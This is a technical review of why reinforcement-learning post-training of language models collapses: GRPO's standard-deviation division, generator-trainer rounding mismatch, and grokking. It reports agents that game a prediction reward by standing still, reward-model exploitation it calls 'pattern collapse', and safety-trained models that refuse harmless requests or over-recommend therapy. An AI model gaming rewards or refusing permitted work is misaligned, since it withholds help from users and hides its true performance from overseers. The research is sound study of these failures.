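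By the end, the agents predicted almost perfectly but never succeeded, and they used all 50 permitted steps. Wang replayed a collapsed 1.7B agent alongside a healthy one. The collapsed agent visited 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for the healthy one, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21%. An agent that stays put and repeats itself can easily predict what it will see next. The collapsed agent also made fewer invalid actions (0.5% against 17.3%), so two natural training signals, prediction accuracy and the rate of invalid actions, had improved.

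The agents could not get out of this state because no reward favored any other behavior. Once every prediction is right, the score stops changing and the extra reward disappears. Without successes, the agents have no task reward to learn from either. Wang resumed one collapsed run without the division, and success stayed at 0% in all eleven tests over the next 50 steps. A developer in this position would have to return to an earlier checkpoint.

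Changing the coefficient λ had little effect, as expected from the algebra. With λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the advantages reached 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, and final success was 1%, 0% and 1%. Lowering λ gradually to zero also failed, because the agent had begun to decline while λ was still 0.068. A faster schedule that reached zero during the early improvement prevented the collapse, and final success was 40.1%.

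### Removing one component at a time

Wang then changed individual components of the 4B household run:

| Prediction reward | Division by standard deviation | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1.0% |
| Yes | No | 51.6% |
| No | Yes | 49.5% |
| No | No | 52.6% |
| Yes | Yes, but groups with no success discarded | 39.6% |
| Random noise with the same variance | Yes | 23.4% |

The first two rows differ only in the division, so the division was necessary for this collapse. In the second and fourth rows, the prediction reward brought no measurable benefit even when it did no harm. Random noise lowered success but did not keep it at zero, presumably because an agent can't learn to earn a random reward. Success seems to stay at zero only when the policy can control the reward signal.

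The division also separated the algorithms that collapsed from those that survived. GiGPO, a GRPO variant that keeps the division, collapsed, while PPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++, none of which divides by a group's own standard deviation, survived. These are single runs, but they suggest that dropping the critic is not itself the problem, since RLOO has no critic either. A developer could leave out the division and still save most of the resources GRPO saves by having no critic. Wang accepts, however, that the division helps when the differences within a group reflect how well the attempts went.

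Results at 8B show that whether a fix works can also depend on model size and seed. In these runs, Wang left the reward unchanged and added a separate loss that trained the agents to predict observations. At 4B, none of the three seeds collapsed, and they finished at 69.3%, 63.5% and 50.0%. Shuffled or random target text worked about as well as the true observations, so the benefit did not come from learning to predict observations.

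At 8B, one seed fell to zero by about step 20 and stayed there. Another finished at 72.4%. The third reached 71.9% by step 40 and then fell to zero around step 85. When the weight of the extra loss was halved, the first seed did not collapse and finished at 65.1%. An 8B run with shuffled text reached 78.6%. The cancelling coefficient cannot explain these collapses, because the separate loss never passes through the division. Their cause is unclear, and a developer who had tested only the 4B model, or only the 8B seed that finished at 72.4%, would have had no reason to expect them.

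### Related failures in mathematics and search

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* independently found the same problem in mathematics training. If all 16 answers in a group are wrong and the reward penalises length, their rewards differ only because of length, so the coefficient cancels again. This helps explain why such a small penalty caused a collapse.

Removing that penalty was less reliable than the first run suggested. The researchers trained from two seeds without it, keeping only a bonus for short correct answers. One run still had 84.4% accuracy after 1,200 steps. The other fell from 87.8% at step 400 to 59.6%, while its average answer shrank from 2,778 tokens to 591. The researchers think this happened because the division also amplifies small differences in length among correct answers. The factor that multiplies a tiny difference can grow without limit, but no advantage in a group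 of 16 can exceed 4, so their claim that the advantages themselves can grow without limit is too strong.

Extra rewards can also prevent a collapse. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a 4B agent that answered questions by searching for information. Its only reward was F1, a measure of the overlap between its answer and the correct one. The agent issued more and more redundant searches without becoming more accurate, and learning stalled. Verma stopped the run near step 600. Another version, which was also rewarded for things like using the retrieved evidence and avoiding unnecessary searches, did not collapse.

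Verma suggests that several different rewards are unlikely to stop providing a signal at the same time. That is plausible, but it rests on very few runs. The design of the extra rewards may matter more than their number. Verma multiplied them by

$$\frac{F_1}{1 + e^{-F_1}}$$

which is zero for a completely wrong answer. A group of such answers therefore earns no extra reward, and there are no small differences for a division to amplify. Without this factor, the agent survived but did worse.

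*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) lists three other systems for search and tool use in which the reward collapsed abruptly under GRPO. One explanation it cites is that improbable wrong answers receive very large values of ρ, the case that clipping does not cover. Another is a mismatch between the text generator and the trainer, which is the subject of the next section.

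### Evidence from safety and preference training

Most of the controlled evidence on policy collapse concerns task success. Wang's experiments and the mathematics and search runs all used rewards that a program can check. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that preference training often relies on a learned stand-in for the true objective and on noisier data. None of the studies below shows that GRPO's division caused a model to lose a protective property.

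The closest evidence comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*. They trained reasoning models on harmful prompts with a reward of 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. Half of the groups of eight answers were entirely unsafe. All the advantages in such a group are zero, which leaves only the usual penalty on KL divergence and a bonus for entropy, if the developer uses one. If the policy can reach only unsafe answers, these two terms pull it towards

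$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda_{KL}}{\lambda_{KL} + \lambda_H}$$

where λ_KL and λ_H are the weights of the penalty and the bonus. If the weights are equal and the reference model gives two unsafe answers probabilities of 90% and 10%, the policy moves towards 75% and 25%. It becomes more varied but no safer. Chen and colleagues observed this on difficult prompts, where the rate of unsafe answers stayed high while their variety increased.

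This is a failure to learn safety, whereas Wang's agents lost an ability they had. A graded safety score could combine the two problems. Eight unsafe answers would rarely tie, and the division would give the least unsafe ones a positive advantage. If the scores differed mainly because of a small bonus for style or brevity, that bonus would determine the update.

Plain GRPO had mixed effects on safety in their tests. For a 4B Qwen3 model, the share of harmful answers fell from 38.2% to 32.6% on one set of prompts but rose from 8.3% to 32.0% on another. An 8B DeepSeek model became much safer, but the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 0.4% to 25.6%. The tests compared models before and after training, so they cannot show whether any change was sudden. The researchers' own method, which includes training directly on examples of safe answers, reduced the average error of an 8B Qwen3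 model to 1.9%, compared with 15.5% under plain GRPO.

PPO can also become unstable in preference training. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* describes training a 7B model on 20,000 ordinary queries and 8,000 that tested harmlessness. The loss converged steadily and the reward rose, but human and GPT-4 judges did not find the answers correspondingly better. The policy had settled into fixed patterns that the reward model scored too highly, a failure the researchers call pattern collapse. Its answers became longer and more predictable.

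Clipping the rewards kept training stable for a while. Of the policy constraints compared, only a penalty on KL divergence or on low entropy kept it stable for long. The final version ran for 10,000 steps. On held-out English prompts about harmlessness, human judges preferred its answers 62% of the time and preferred the answers from the model before reinforcement learning 5% of the time.

Anthropic had reported similar difficulties a year earlier in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The researchers trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion weights, and stopped some runs early because they became unstable. Smaller models were generally harder to stabilise, probably because the reward models were trained on text from 52B models.

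At an earlier stage of that project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed slight displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and neglected helpfulness. Refusing is easy to learn, but the policies could learn little about better responses from the data because annotators had been choosing the more harmful of two answers. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

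## When the fast text generator and the trainer disagree

A controlled experiment with a model of 30 billion weights found that training can fail solely because the text generator and the trainer assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens, a difference called the training-inference mismatch.

### Why the same weights give different probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the earlier ones. Generators, such as vLLM and SGLang, are programs that do this quickly for many prompts at once. The trainer works on finished answers, so it can process all the tokens of an answer in parallel, and it also computes gradients. Developers run both and regularly copy the trainer's new weights to the generator.

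Both programs round their numbers, so the order of additions affects the result. The usual 16-bit format, BF16, has no number between 1 and about 1.0078, so adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1, and adding another 0.003 gives 1 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and 1.006 rounds to 1.0078.

The order depends on how many requests the generator handles together, which determines how it splits up its sums. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a graphics processor gets exactly the same result every time it repeats one matrix multiplication on the same data. But the number of requests varies. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the same prompt can therefore produce different outputs depending on what else is in the batch.

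The problem is larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts the program selects. Yu and colleagues compared the two programs' raw outputs and found only small differences in an ordinary ("dense") model. In a mixture-of-experts model, most differences were also small, but a few were very large, and these became more common as the programs selected different experts in more layers.

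### How a small disagreement biases the update

For a token y_t that follows the text h_t, the mismatch is

$$m_t = \ln \pi_{\text{train}}(y_t \mid h_t) - \ln \pi_{\text{gen}}(y_t \mid h_t)$$

where π_train and π_gen are the trainer's and the generator's probabilities under the same weights. At m_t = 1, the trainer considers the token 2.7 times as probable as the generator does. In a run described in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, the average size of m_t was small, but the largest values came close to 1. In another example, the generator continued "The problem states" with "that", while the trainer's most probable continuation was a colon and a line break.

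The policy-gradient formula is correct only if training is "on-policy", meaning that the answers come from the same distribution whose gradient the trainer computes. The mismatch between the generator and the trainer makes training off-policy, because the answers come from the generator's distribution while the trainer adjusts its own.

Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, split the expected update at one position in an answer into two parts:

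$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{gen}}[A\,s] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{gen}}[A]\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{gen}}[s]}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\text{Cov}_{\text{gen}}(A, s)}_{\text{signal}}$$

Here A is the advantage and s is the gradient of ln π_train for the sampled token. Only the covariance depends on which tokens led to which rewards. On-policy, the average of s is zero, so the drift disappears. With a mismatch, the drift pulls the trainer towards the generator where the average advantage is positive and away from it where that average is negative.

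Suppose a policy chooses between two words, and every answer earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The trainer gives the first word probability p, and the generator gives it q. If the only adjustable number is the log-odds of the first word, its average drift equals q − p. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, updates raise p on average. This would stop at p = 0.6 if the generator stayed fixed, but the developer copies the new weights to it. If the generator's rounding always adds 0.1 to the first word's probability, q is then 0.7 and p keeps rising, so a small constant error can move the policy a long way.

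GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which would remove the drift in this example but not in general, because the advantages average to zero over whole answers but not at each position within them. Text leading to a correct answer has a positive average advantage, and text that already contains a mistake has a negative one.

Marek and Ryabinin tested this by adding a fixed random offset to the generator's weights. Larger offsets caused earlier collapses. One existing correction method failed at about step 160, then 80, then 20 as the offset grew. Subtracting the drift, which they call score centering, kept training stable even at the largest offset. This is good evidence that drift caused these collapses, although the offsets were deliberately severe. Marek and Ryabinin argue that milder mismatch does the same damage over more steps, which would explain why some developers find 8-bit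 generators stable while others see 16-bit runs diverge.

### Training with exact agreement

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (May 2026) introduced VeXact to isolate the effect of mismatch. VeXact is a text generator whose token probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. It shares the trainer's model code and performs every sum in a fixed order, whatever the batch size.

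The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on mathematics problems with VeXact and with vLLM. They used REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes one update per batch and has no clipping that could hide the effect.

| Measurement | vLLM, before the decline | vLLM, after the decline | VeXact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.574 | 0.255 | 0.753 |
| Reward on held-out competition problems | 0.293 | 0.067 | 0.534 |

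The vLLM run began to decline after step 280 and lost more than half of its training reward, while the VeXact run kept improving. A single pair of runs can differ by chance, but a dense model with 1.7 billion weights showed the same contrast. In further GRPO experiments, VeXact was also more stable across three seeds, on a second set of mathematics problems, and with a Llama model. Mismatch is therefore a well-established cause of failure in this kind of training.

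### Why neither source of old probabilities works

GRPO and PPO clip a ratio that divides a token's current probability by its old probability, the one it had when the policy generated it. The trainer can recompute this old probability, or the generator can pass on the value it used when sampling. In the VeXact experiments, both methods failed.

Suppose the generator gives a token probability 0.50, while the trainer gives it 0.39 with the same weights. If the trainer recomputes the old probability, the ratio starts at 0.39/0.39 = 1. But the generator writes this token 28% more often than the trainer would, and nothing corrects for that. In the experiments, this error was systematic and shifted the loss more for tokens with negative advantages than for those with positive ones.

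With recomputed probabilities, a 1.7B model's training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps. It partly recovered, then began to drop again around step 1,610 and was close to zero by step 1,665. With VeXact, the reward stayed around 0.93.

If the trainer uses the generator's probability instead, the ratio starts at 0.39/0.50 = 0.78. This accounts for how the generator sampled the token, but 0.78 is already below the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, so a token with a negative advantage contributes nothing to the update. The gradient still comes from the trainer's arithmetic, so an update that makes a good token more probable in the trainer may not do so in the generator.

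The researchers checked this over the first ten steps of training on school mathematics. With vLLM, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to their advantage, while none did with VeXact. The zero is surprising because a right and a wrong answer often begin with the same token, which cannot become both more and less probable. The contrast supports the explanation, but the exact percentages may not be accurate.

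### How training can increase the mismatch

Rounding errors might seem to be a fixed property of the software, but in some runs the mismatch grows during training. Liu, Li and Fu (2025), in *When Speed Kills Stability*, described a vicious cycle of this kind in an early account of the problem. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, proposed a mechanism. They write the objective that the trainer actually optimises as

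$$J' = J + \Delta J, \qquad \Delta J \approx \sum_t \text{Cov}\big(X_t,\; 1/k_t\big), \qquad k_t = e^{m_t}$$

J is the intended objective, X_t is a token's normal contribution to it, and k_t is the trainer's probability for the token divided by the generator's. If the mismatch is unrelated to the tokens' contributions, the covariance is zero and does no harm. If they are related, training can increase J′ by strengthening the relationship, which tends to enlarge the mismatch without improving the answers. Dong and colleagues call this objective-level hacking. Unlike reward hacking, it can happen even when the reward has no flaw, because it requires only that individual tokens are weighted wrongly.

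To test the idea, they took a 30B mixture-of-experts model in a set-up where the mismatch did not grow abnormally and multiplied the weight of every token with a probability below 10% by 3, 2 or 1.2. The mismatch grew in all three cases, faster with larger factors, and performance declined irreversibly. Reducing the weights of these tokens also made the mismatch grow. Random weights averaging 1 did not make it grow, so the cause was bias in the weights, not noise.

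Clipping biases the weights too, because it removes certain tokens from the update. The mismatch grew faster with tighter clipping, even though clipping affected fewer than 0.4% of tokens. So a setting that developers use to stabilise training may make this problem worse.

Dong and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which biased weights increase the mismatch, and the larger mismatch biases the weights further. Over the same number of steps, their mismatch measure rose from 0.0142 to 0.0266 in the mixture-of-experts model but only from 0.0106 to 0.0108 in a dense one. They also report that returning to an earlier checkpoint or changing the data did not prevent the collapse. A developer who restarts such a run should therefore also change the training set-up.

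The weight experiments show that biased weights make the mismatch grow, but the biased weights could have reduced performance directly. The VeXact experiments show that the mismatch causes the decline in performance, because removing the mismatch prevented it.

*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) qualifies the account in which the mismatch grows during training. It separates rounding differences from policy lag, which arises when the generator still uses old weights. With an 8-bit generator, the rounding part stayed at about 0.02 per token throughout training. The lag part grew roughly a hundredfold when the generator kept its initial weights. But these runs lasted only 40 steps, and other researchers have seen the rounding part grow in dense models over several hundred steps.

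### Smaller updates

In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a dense 4B model on mathematics. At a learning rate of 0.000001, the mismatch between the generator and the trainer rose and accuracy collapsed at about the same time, around step 300. At a tenth of that rate, the mismatch stayed low. The learning rate does not affect how either program rounds, so the size of the mismatch must depend on the weights that training has produced. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the mismatch is larger where the loss is sharply curved, but they did not test this.

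A low learning rate throughout would make the early, healthy part of training needlessly slow. The schedule therefore starts at the full rate and halves it at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its initial value. The interval is about 1.8 times the number of steps before answers suddenly become longer, a factor based on just two models. In the 4B model, answers lengthened around step 110. Halving the rate every 125 or 204 steps kept training stable, while halving it every 250 steps only delayed the collapse.

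They argue on theoretical grounds that progress per step shrinks in proportion to the learning rate, while the damage from random noise shrinks with its square. At a tenth of the rate, each step makes a tenth of the progress but suffers a hundredth of the noise damage. In the same formula, the main effect of bias shrinks only in proportion to the learning rate. Dong and colleagues found that bias drives the growth, so the theory does not fully explain why the lower rate worked.

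In some cases, a lower rate may only delay the failure. When Li and colleagues halved it in runs with an outdated generator, the policy drifted along the same path at half the speed. A more direct remedy for the outdated generator would be to send it new weights more often. Zhang and colleagues, who sent their generator new weights after every update, report that their slow run differed from their fast one in more than speed.

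### Comparing the remedies

Importance sampling multiplies each token's update by k_t, so that tokens the generator writes too often count for less. In principle this corrects the token probabilities exactly, but a few tokens have very large ratios. Using measurements from a trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues calculated that exact weights made the upper bound on the gradient's error more than twenty times as large as with no correction. Weights for whole answers are even less stable because they multiply the ratios of all the tokens. A steady mismatch of 0.001 per token over 5,000 tokens gives a weight of e⁵, or about 148.

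Developers therefore truncate the weights, often at 2 or 3, which brings back some of the bias. A fixed limit mainly affects tokens the model was unsure about. Yu and colleagues showed that

$$k_t = p_t + (1-p_t)\,e^{\varepsilon_t}$$

where p_t is the trainer's probability for the token and ε_t is the difference between the two programs' log-odds. With ε_t = 1, a token with probability 0.99 has a weight of 1.02, and one with probability 0.1 has a weight of 2.55. Their method truncates ε_t instead, which lowers the limit on the weight as the model becomes more certain. It had the best average mathematics score on all three mixture-of-experts models they tested.

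Developers can also reject whole answers whose accumulated mismatch is too large. In the VeXact experiments, combining truncation with rejection gave results close to those of exact agreement. But rejection may discard informative answers, and without an exact run for comparison, a developer has little basis for choosing the thresholds.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, reduced the rounding error itself by switching from BF16 to FP16. Both formats use 16 bits, but FP16 represents numbers near 1 eight times as finely. Its largest value is about 66,000, so the trainer has to rescale the loss to keep gradients within range, which standard software does automatically. The switch made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller.

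The test used 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5B model could already solve between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound algorithm should reach nearly 100% accuracy. With BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. Truncated token weights raised the peaks to 82% and 88% but did not prevent the collapse. Rejecting answers with a large mismatch kept training stable, but accuracy peaked at 95%. With FP16, even a basic policy gradient with untruncated weights reached 99%.

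Zhang and colleagues got different results with their 4B model. FP16 training collapsed much as BF16 training had, and truncated token weights were the only importance-sampling correction that prevented a collapse. The two groups used different models, data and training settings, so a fix that works in one set-up may not work in another.

| Remedy | What it addresses | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
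| Truncated importance weights | Difference between sampling and training probabilities | Often one extra forward pass | Truncation leaves some bias |
| Rejecting answers | Answers with a large total mismatch | Discarded answers | Thresholds are hard to choose |
| Score centering | Drift | Under 1% more time | Weak when the generator's weights are old |
| FP16 in both programs | Most rounding differences | No loss of speed | Narrow number range; one reported collapse |
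| 32-bit generation | Rounding in the generator | Generation almost three times slower | Too slow for large runs |
| Identical kernels | All rounding differences | Special software and slower generation | Does not address old weights |
| Lower learning rate | Growth of the mismatch | Slower learning | Fails if it starts too late |

Kernels are the low-level routines that do the arithmetic. The extra forward pass in the first row is necessary when the trainer makes several updates from each batch. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, the extra pass is a quarter of the trainer's computation.

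The best remedy depends on the cause of the mismatch. Marek and Ryabinin trained a 30B model with 8-bit generation, and the training needed no correction over 800 steps. With the most severe rounding they tried, score centering reached 30% accuracy, truncated weights reached 12%, and every other method ended below 5%. When Li and colleagues left the generator with its initial weights for 40 steps, score centering alone reached 12.2% on a number puzzle. Adding truncated weights raised this to 32.0%, compared with 46.5% for on-policy training.

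### Implications for safety training

None of the formulas above depends on what the reward measures, so training that uses the same two programs to reward safe answers has the same biased updates. But these experiments used mathematics problems and number puzzles, so they provide no direct evidence about refusals or other protective properties.

Longer answers may make this problem much worse. Zhang and colleagues proved that the error in the gradient is at most a constant times the square of the answer's length. This limit is 25,600 times lower for a 50-token refusal than for an 8,000-token solution, so training on short refusals may be fairly safe. A reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens before it refuses would lose that advantage. A run that mixes short refusals with long mathematical solutions might lose it too, because both kinds of answer update the same weights.

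Training can collapse even when it updates only a small adapter. In one of Qi and colleagues' mathematics experiments, training a rank-32 LoRA adapter collapsed after roughly 600 steps with BF16 but remained stable with FP16.

A mismatch can also make a safety test misleading, because the trainer optimises the policy under its own arithmetic but users receive text from a generator. In runs that later collapsed, Qi and colleagues found that the same weights gave some tokens a probability near 1 in one program and near 0 in the other. A reference test should therefore use the same generator and number format as the deployed model.

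The most informative missing experiment would repeat the VeXact comparison with a reward for safe answers and measure refusals throughout training. The existing experiments computed rewards by checking answers against known solutions, so this one would also need a learned reward model. Errors in that model could hide the effect of the mismatch or add to it.

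## Grokking, and whether sudden changes are truly discontinuous

In grokking, a network suddenly starts to answer new examples correctly, long after it has fitted its training data. Grokking is a gain rather than a loss, and is only an analogy for the collapse of a protective property. But researchers have worked out in detail how some small networks that grok compute their answers, so they can check whether a change that looks sudden on a chart is also sudden inside the network.

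### Learning to add on a clock

In modular addition, numbers wrap round at a fixed value called the modulus, as hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 97, 60 + 50 equals 13. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on part of the table for operations like this one and tested them on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so a network could learn what "60" meant only from the equations that contained it.

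The best-known grokking run used half of the table for division modulo 97 as training data. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half hardly improved until step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000.

The delay depends strongly on the amount of data. On another task, with 25 to 30% of the table available, removing one percentage point lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50%. At that rate, removing five points would make the wait five to eight times as long. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rise together, so there is no grokking.

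### What changes before accuracy does

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds with a modulus of 113. It turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and gives each possible answer c a score close to a weighted sum of waves:

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

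Here a and b are the numbers to add, and α_k is the weight of the wave with frequency k. The network used five key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Every wave peaks at the correct answer, but a single wave gives some wrong answers nearly the same score. At frequency 14, an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. With all five waves equally weighted, that wrong answer scores 1.4 and the correct one scores 5.

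Removing the key frequencies from the network's internal signals made its loss worse than that of uniform guessing, while removing all the other frequencies from its output reduced the loss by 70%. These results are strong evidence that the network uses this method.

Once the researchers knew the method, they could define two progress measures, which track the growth of the rule during training. The restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the output, so it falls as the rule develops. The excluded loss is the loss on the training data when those frequencies are removed, and it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

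| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Progress measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | Restricted loss high, excluded loss falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Flat | Restricted loss falls, excluded loss rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Restricted loss keeps falling, excluded loss levels off |

The rule therefore grew for 8,000 epochs while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The sudden improvement came when the network lost the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the rule on new examples.

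These measures explain the jump after the fact, but they depend on frequencies that the researchers identified in the finished network. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have predicted when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers usually derive progress measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

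### Why the rule replaces memorisation

Weight decay adds a penalty on the size of the weights to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta\|^2$$

The norm ‖θ‖ is the size of the weights θ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Once the network answers every training example correctly, training can still reduce the total loss by finding smaller weights that produce equally confident answers.

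*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) argues that this pressure causes grokking. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out a particular computation. The explanation requires two circuits, one that memorises and one that follows the rule. The rule-following circuit takes longer to learn but needs smaller weights for the same confidence, so training builds the memorising circuit first and then gradually replaces it with the rule-following one.

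Which circuit is more efficient depends on the size of the dataset, because a memorising circuit has to store every additional example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorising needs a norm of 0.02 per example, while the rule needs a norm of 30 however many examples there are. Memorising is then more efficient with 1,000 examples, where it needs a norm of 20, but less efficient with 3,000, where it needs 60. The two are equally efficient at 1,500 examples, which is the critical size.

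Varma and colleagues tested this by comparing networks trained on random labels, which can only be memorised, with networks that relied almost entirely on the rule. As the dataset grew, only the memorising networks needed larger weights.

The evidence on whether grokking needs weight decay is mixed. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or some other regularisation. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024), DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues also found that unregularised networks kept their memorised solutions. They measured each network's complexity by how small they could compress it without changing its loss much. In regularised networks, complexity rose during memorisation and fell as the networks generalised. But Power and colleagues' best-known run grokked without weight decay. Varma and colleagues therefore call their own explanation incomplete and suspect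 that gradient descent also favours efficient solutions, though more weakly than weight decay does.

The starting size of the weights also affects whether grokking occurs. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that grokking on such non-arithmetic data depends on greatly inflated initial weights, and that known studies that don't inflate the weights report ordinary learning. A long hidden build-up may therefore be uncommon in ordinary training.

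### Ungrokking and late loss of generalisation

The circuit account predicts that grokking can also run backwards, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They took networks that had learned modular addition perfectly and continued training them on a small part of the same data. When this part was below the critical size, memorising became the more efficient solution again, and test accuracy fell from 100% to almost zero. The remaining examples were all consistent with the rule, so removing data was enough to destroy the ability.

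Final accuracy dropped sharply around one dataset size, and that size did not change with the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts. The drop appears when comparing finished runs with different amounts of data, so it does not show how quickly any one network lost the rule.

*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) reports that networks lost their ability to generalise although their training data did not change. A small network was trained on a subset of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, for about 10 million steps without weight decay. Its test accuracy rose after step 100,000, peaked around step 1,000,000 and later fell, while its training accuracy stayed perfect. A transformer trained on modular addition also stopped generalising.

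They describe both falls as a return to chance, but the MNIST network still classified about 50% of test images correctly, whereas guessing among ten digits would give 10%. Its fall came somewhere in the last nine-tenths of the run, so it could have taken millions of steps. They had reported in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) that, with weight decay, test accuracy on MNIST dipped slightly and then levelled off. Varma and colleagues' theory assumes weight decay, so it does not cover the fall without it.

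Prakash and Martin found what they call correlation traps in the collapsed networks. To detect these traps, they shuffled the entries of a weight matrix, which destroys any learned pattern but keeps the values, and looked for eigenvalues far larger than a random matrix would have. A few extremely large weights can produce such outliers. Zhao and colleagues also saw unusually large weights in classifiers after catastrophic overfitting, but this similarity does not establish a common cause.

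### A collapse that follows the learning-rate schedule

The biography experiments of Paudel and Sheshappanavar are closer to a collapse in the robustness sense, because the models abruptly lost stored knowledge. The timing depended on the learning rate. Under the standard schedule, which gradually lowers the rate from 0.0005 to 0.00005, the models with 25 million weights began to collapse when the rate fell to between 0.00016 and 0.00010. Runs four times as long collapsed at the same fraction of the schedule, so the number of steps was not the cause.

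Either the act of lowering the rate or the time spent at low rates could have been responsible. To separate the two, Paudel and Sheshappanavar took healthy models from two seeds and held each at a fixed rate for up to 500 passes through the data:

| Fixed learning rate | Passes before collapse, seed 1 | Passes before collapse, seed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 (250 passes only) | No collapse | No collapse |
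| 0.0004 | No collapse | No collapse |
| 0.0003 | No collapse | 470 |
| 0.0002 | 220 | 410 |
| 0.00015 | 260 | 170 |
| 0.00012 | 270 | 290 |
| 0.0001 | 250 | 270 |
| 0.00008 | About 420 | 360 |
| 0.00005 | No collapse, but eroded | 430 |

All eight models held at a constant rate between 0.0001 and 0.0002 collapsed, so time spent in this range is enough to cause collapse. The exact range does not apply to other models, since two of the three models with 50 million weights collapsed at about 0.00038.

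The damage was hard to undo. After another 250 passes at the original high learning rate, three collapsed models held 0.13 to 0.16 bits of knowledge per weight, while a new model reached 0.27 in the same time. It worked better to prevent the collapse by keeping the learning rate high and lowering it only in the last tenth of training, which raised final knowledge 2.7-fold at 25 million weights and 4.3-fold at 50 million. In the collapsed models, weights in the output layer had grown unchecked around the item the models could not predict, and slowing learning in that layer also prevented the failure.

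This differs, unhelpfully for a developer, from the mismatch between generator and trainer, where a lower learning rate kept some runs stable. One of three full-precision models with 50 million weights also crashed, so the problem is not confined to low-precision weights. Within a run, the training loss rose by 0.14 to 0.19 at the collapse, which is small relative to the lost knowledge but large enough for a developer to see.

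### Finer checkpoints and continuous scores

Training changes a model's weights in small, finite steps, so "discontinuous" has no strict meaning within a single run. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, explain that physical laws are smooth and that true discontinuities appear only in the limit of very large systems. Researchers can test whether a change still looks abrupt when they measure it differently or enlarge the system.

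Part of grokking's apparent suddenness comes from charts with a logarithmic time axis. On these charts, the rise between steps 100,000 and 1,000,000 in Power and colleagues' run is no wider than the interval from step 1,000 to step 10,000. On a linear axis, it would take up as much as nine-tenths of the run. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the final phase lasted 4,600 of 40,000 epochs, or 11.5% of the run, although most of the gain in accuracy may have come in a shorter part of that phase. Catastrophic overfitting is much faster, but Pan still found intermediate values when he measured a 75-batch fall every 25 batches.

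A pass mark can also turn gradual improvement into an apparent jump. This was the central point in an earlier debate about model size. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, and argued that one cannot predict such abilities by extrapolating from small models. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that scores with a threshold partly manufacture the jumps. Suppose that an answer has ten digits and counts as correct only if all ten are right:

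| Accuracy per digit | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete answers correct | 0.1% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

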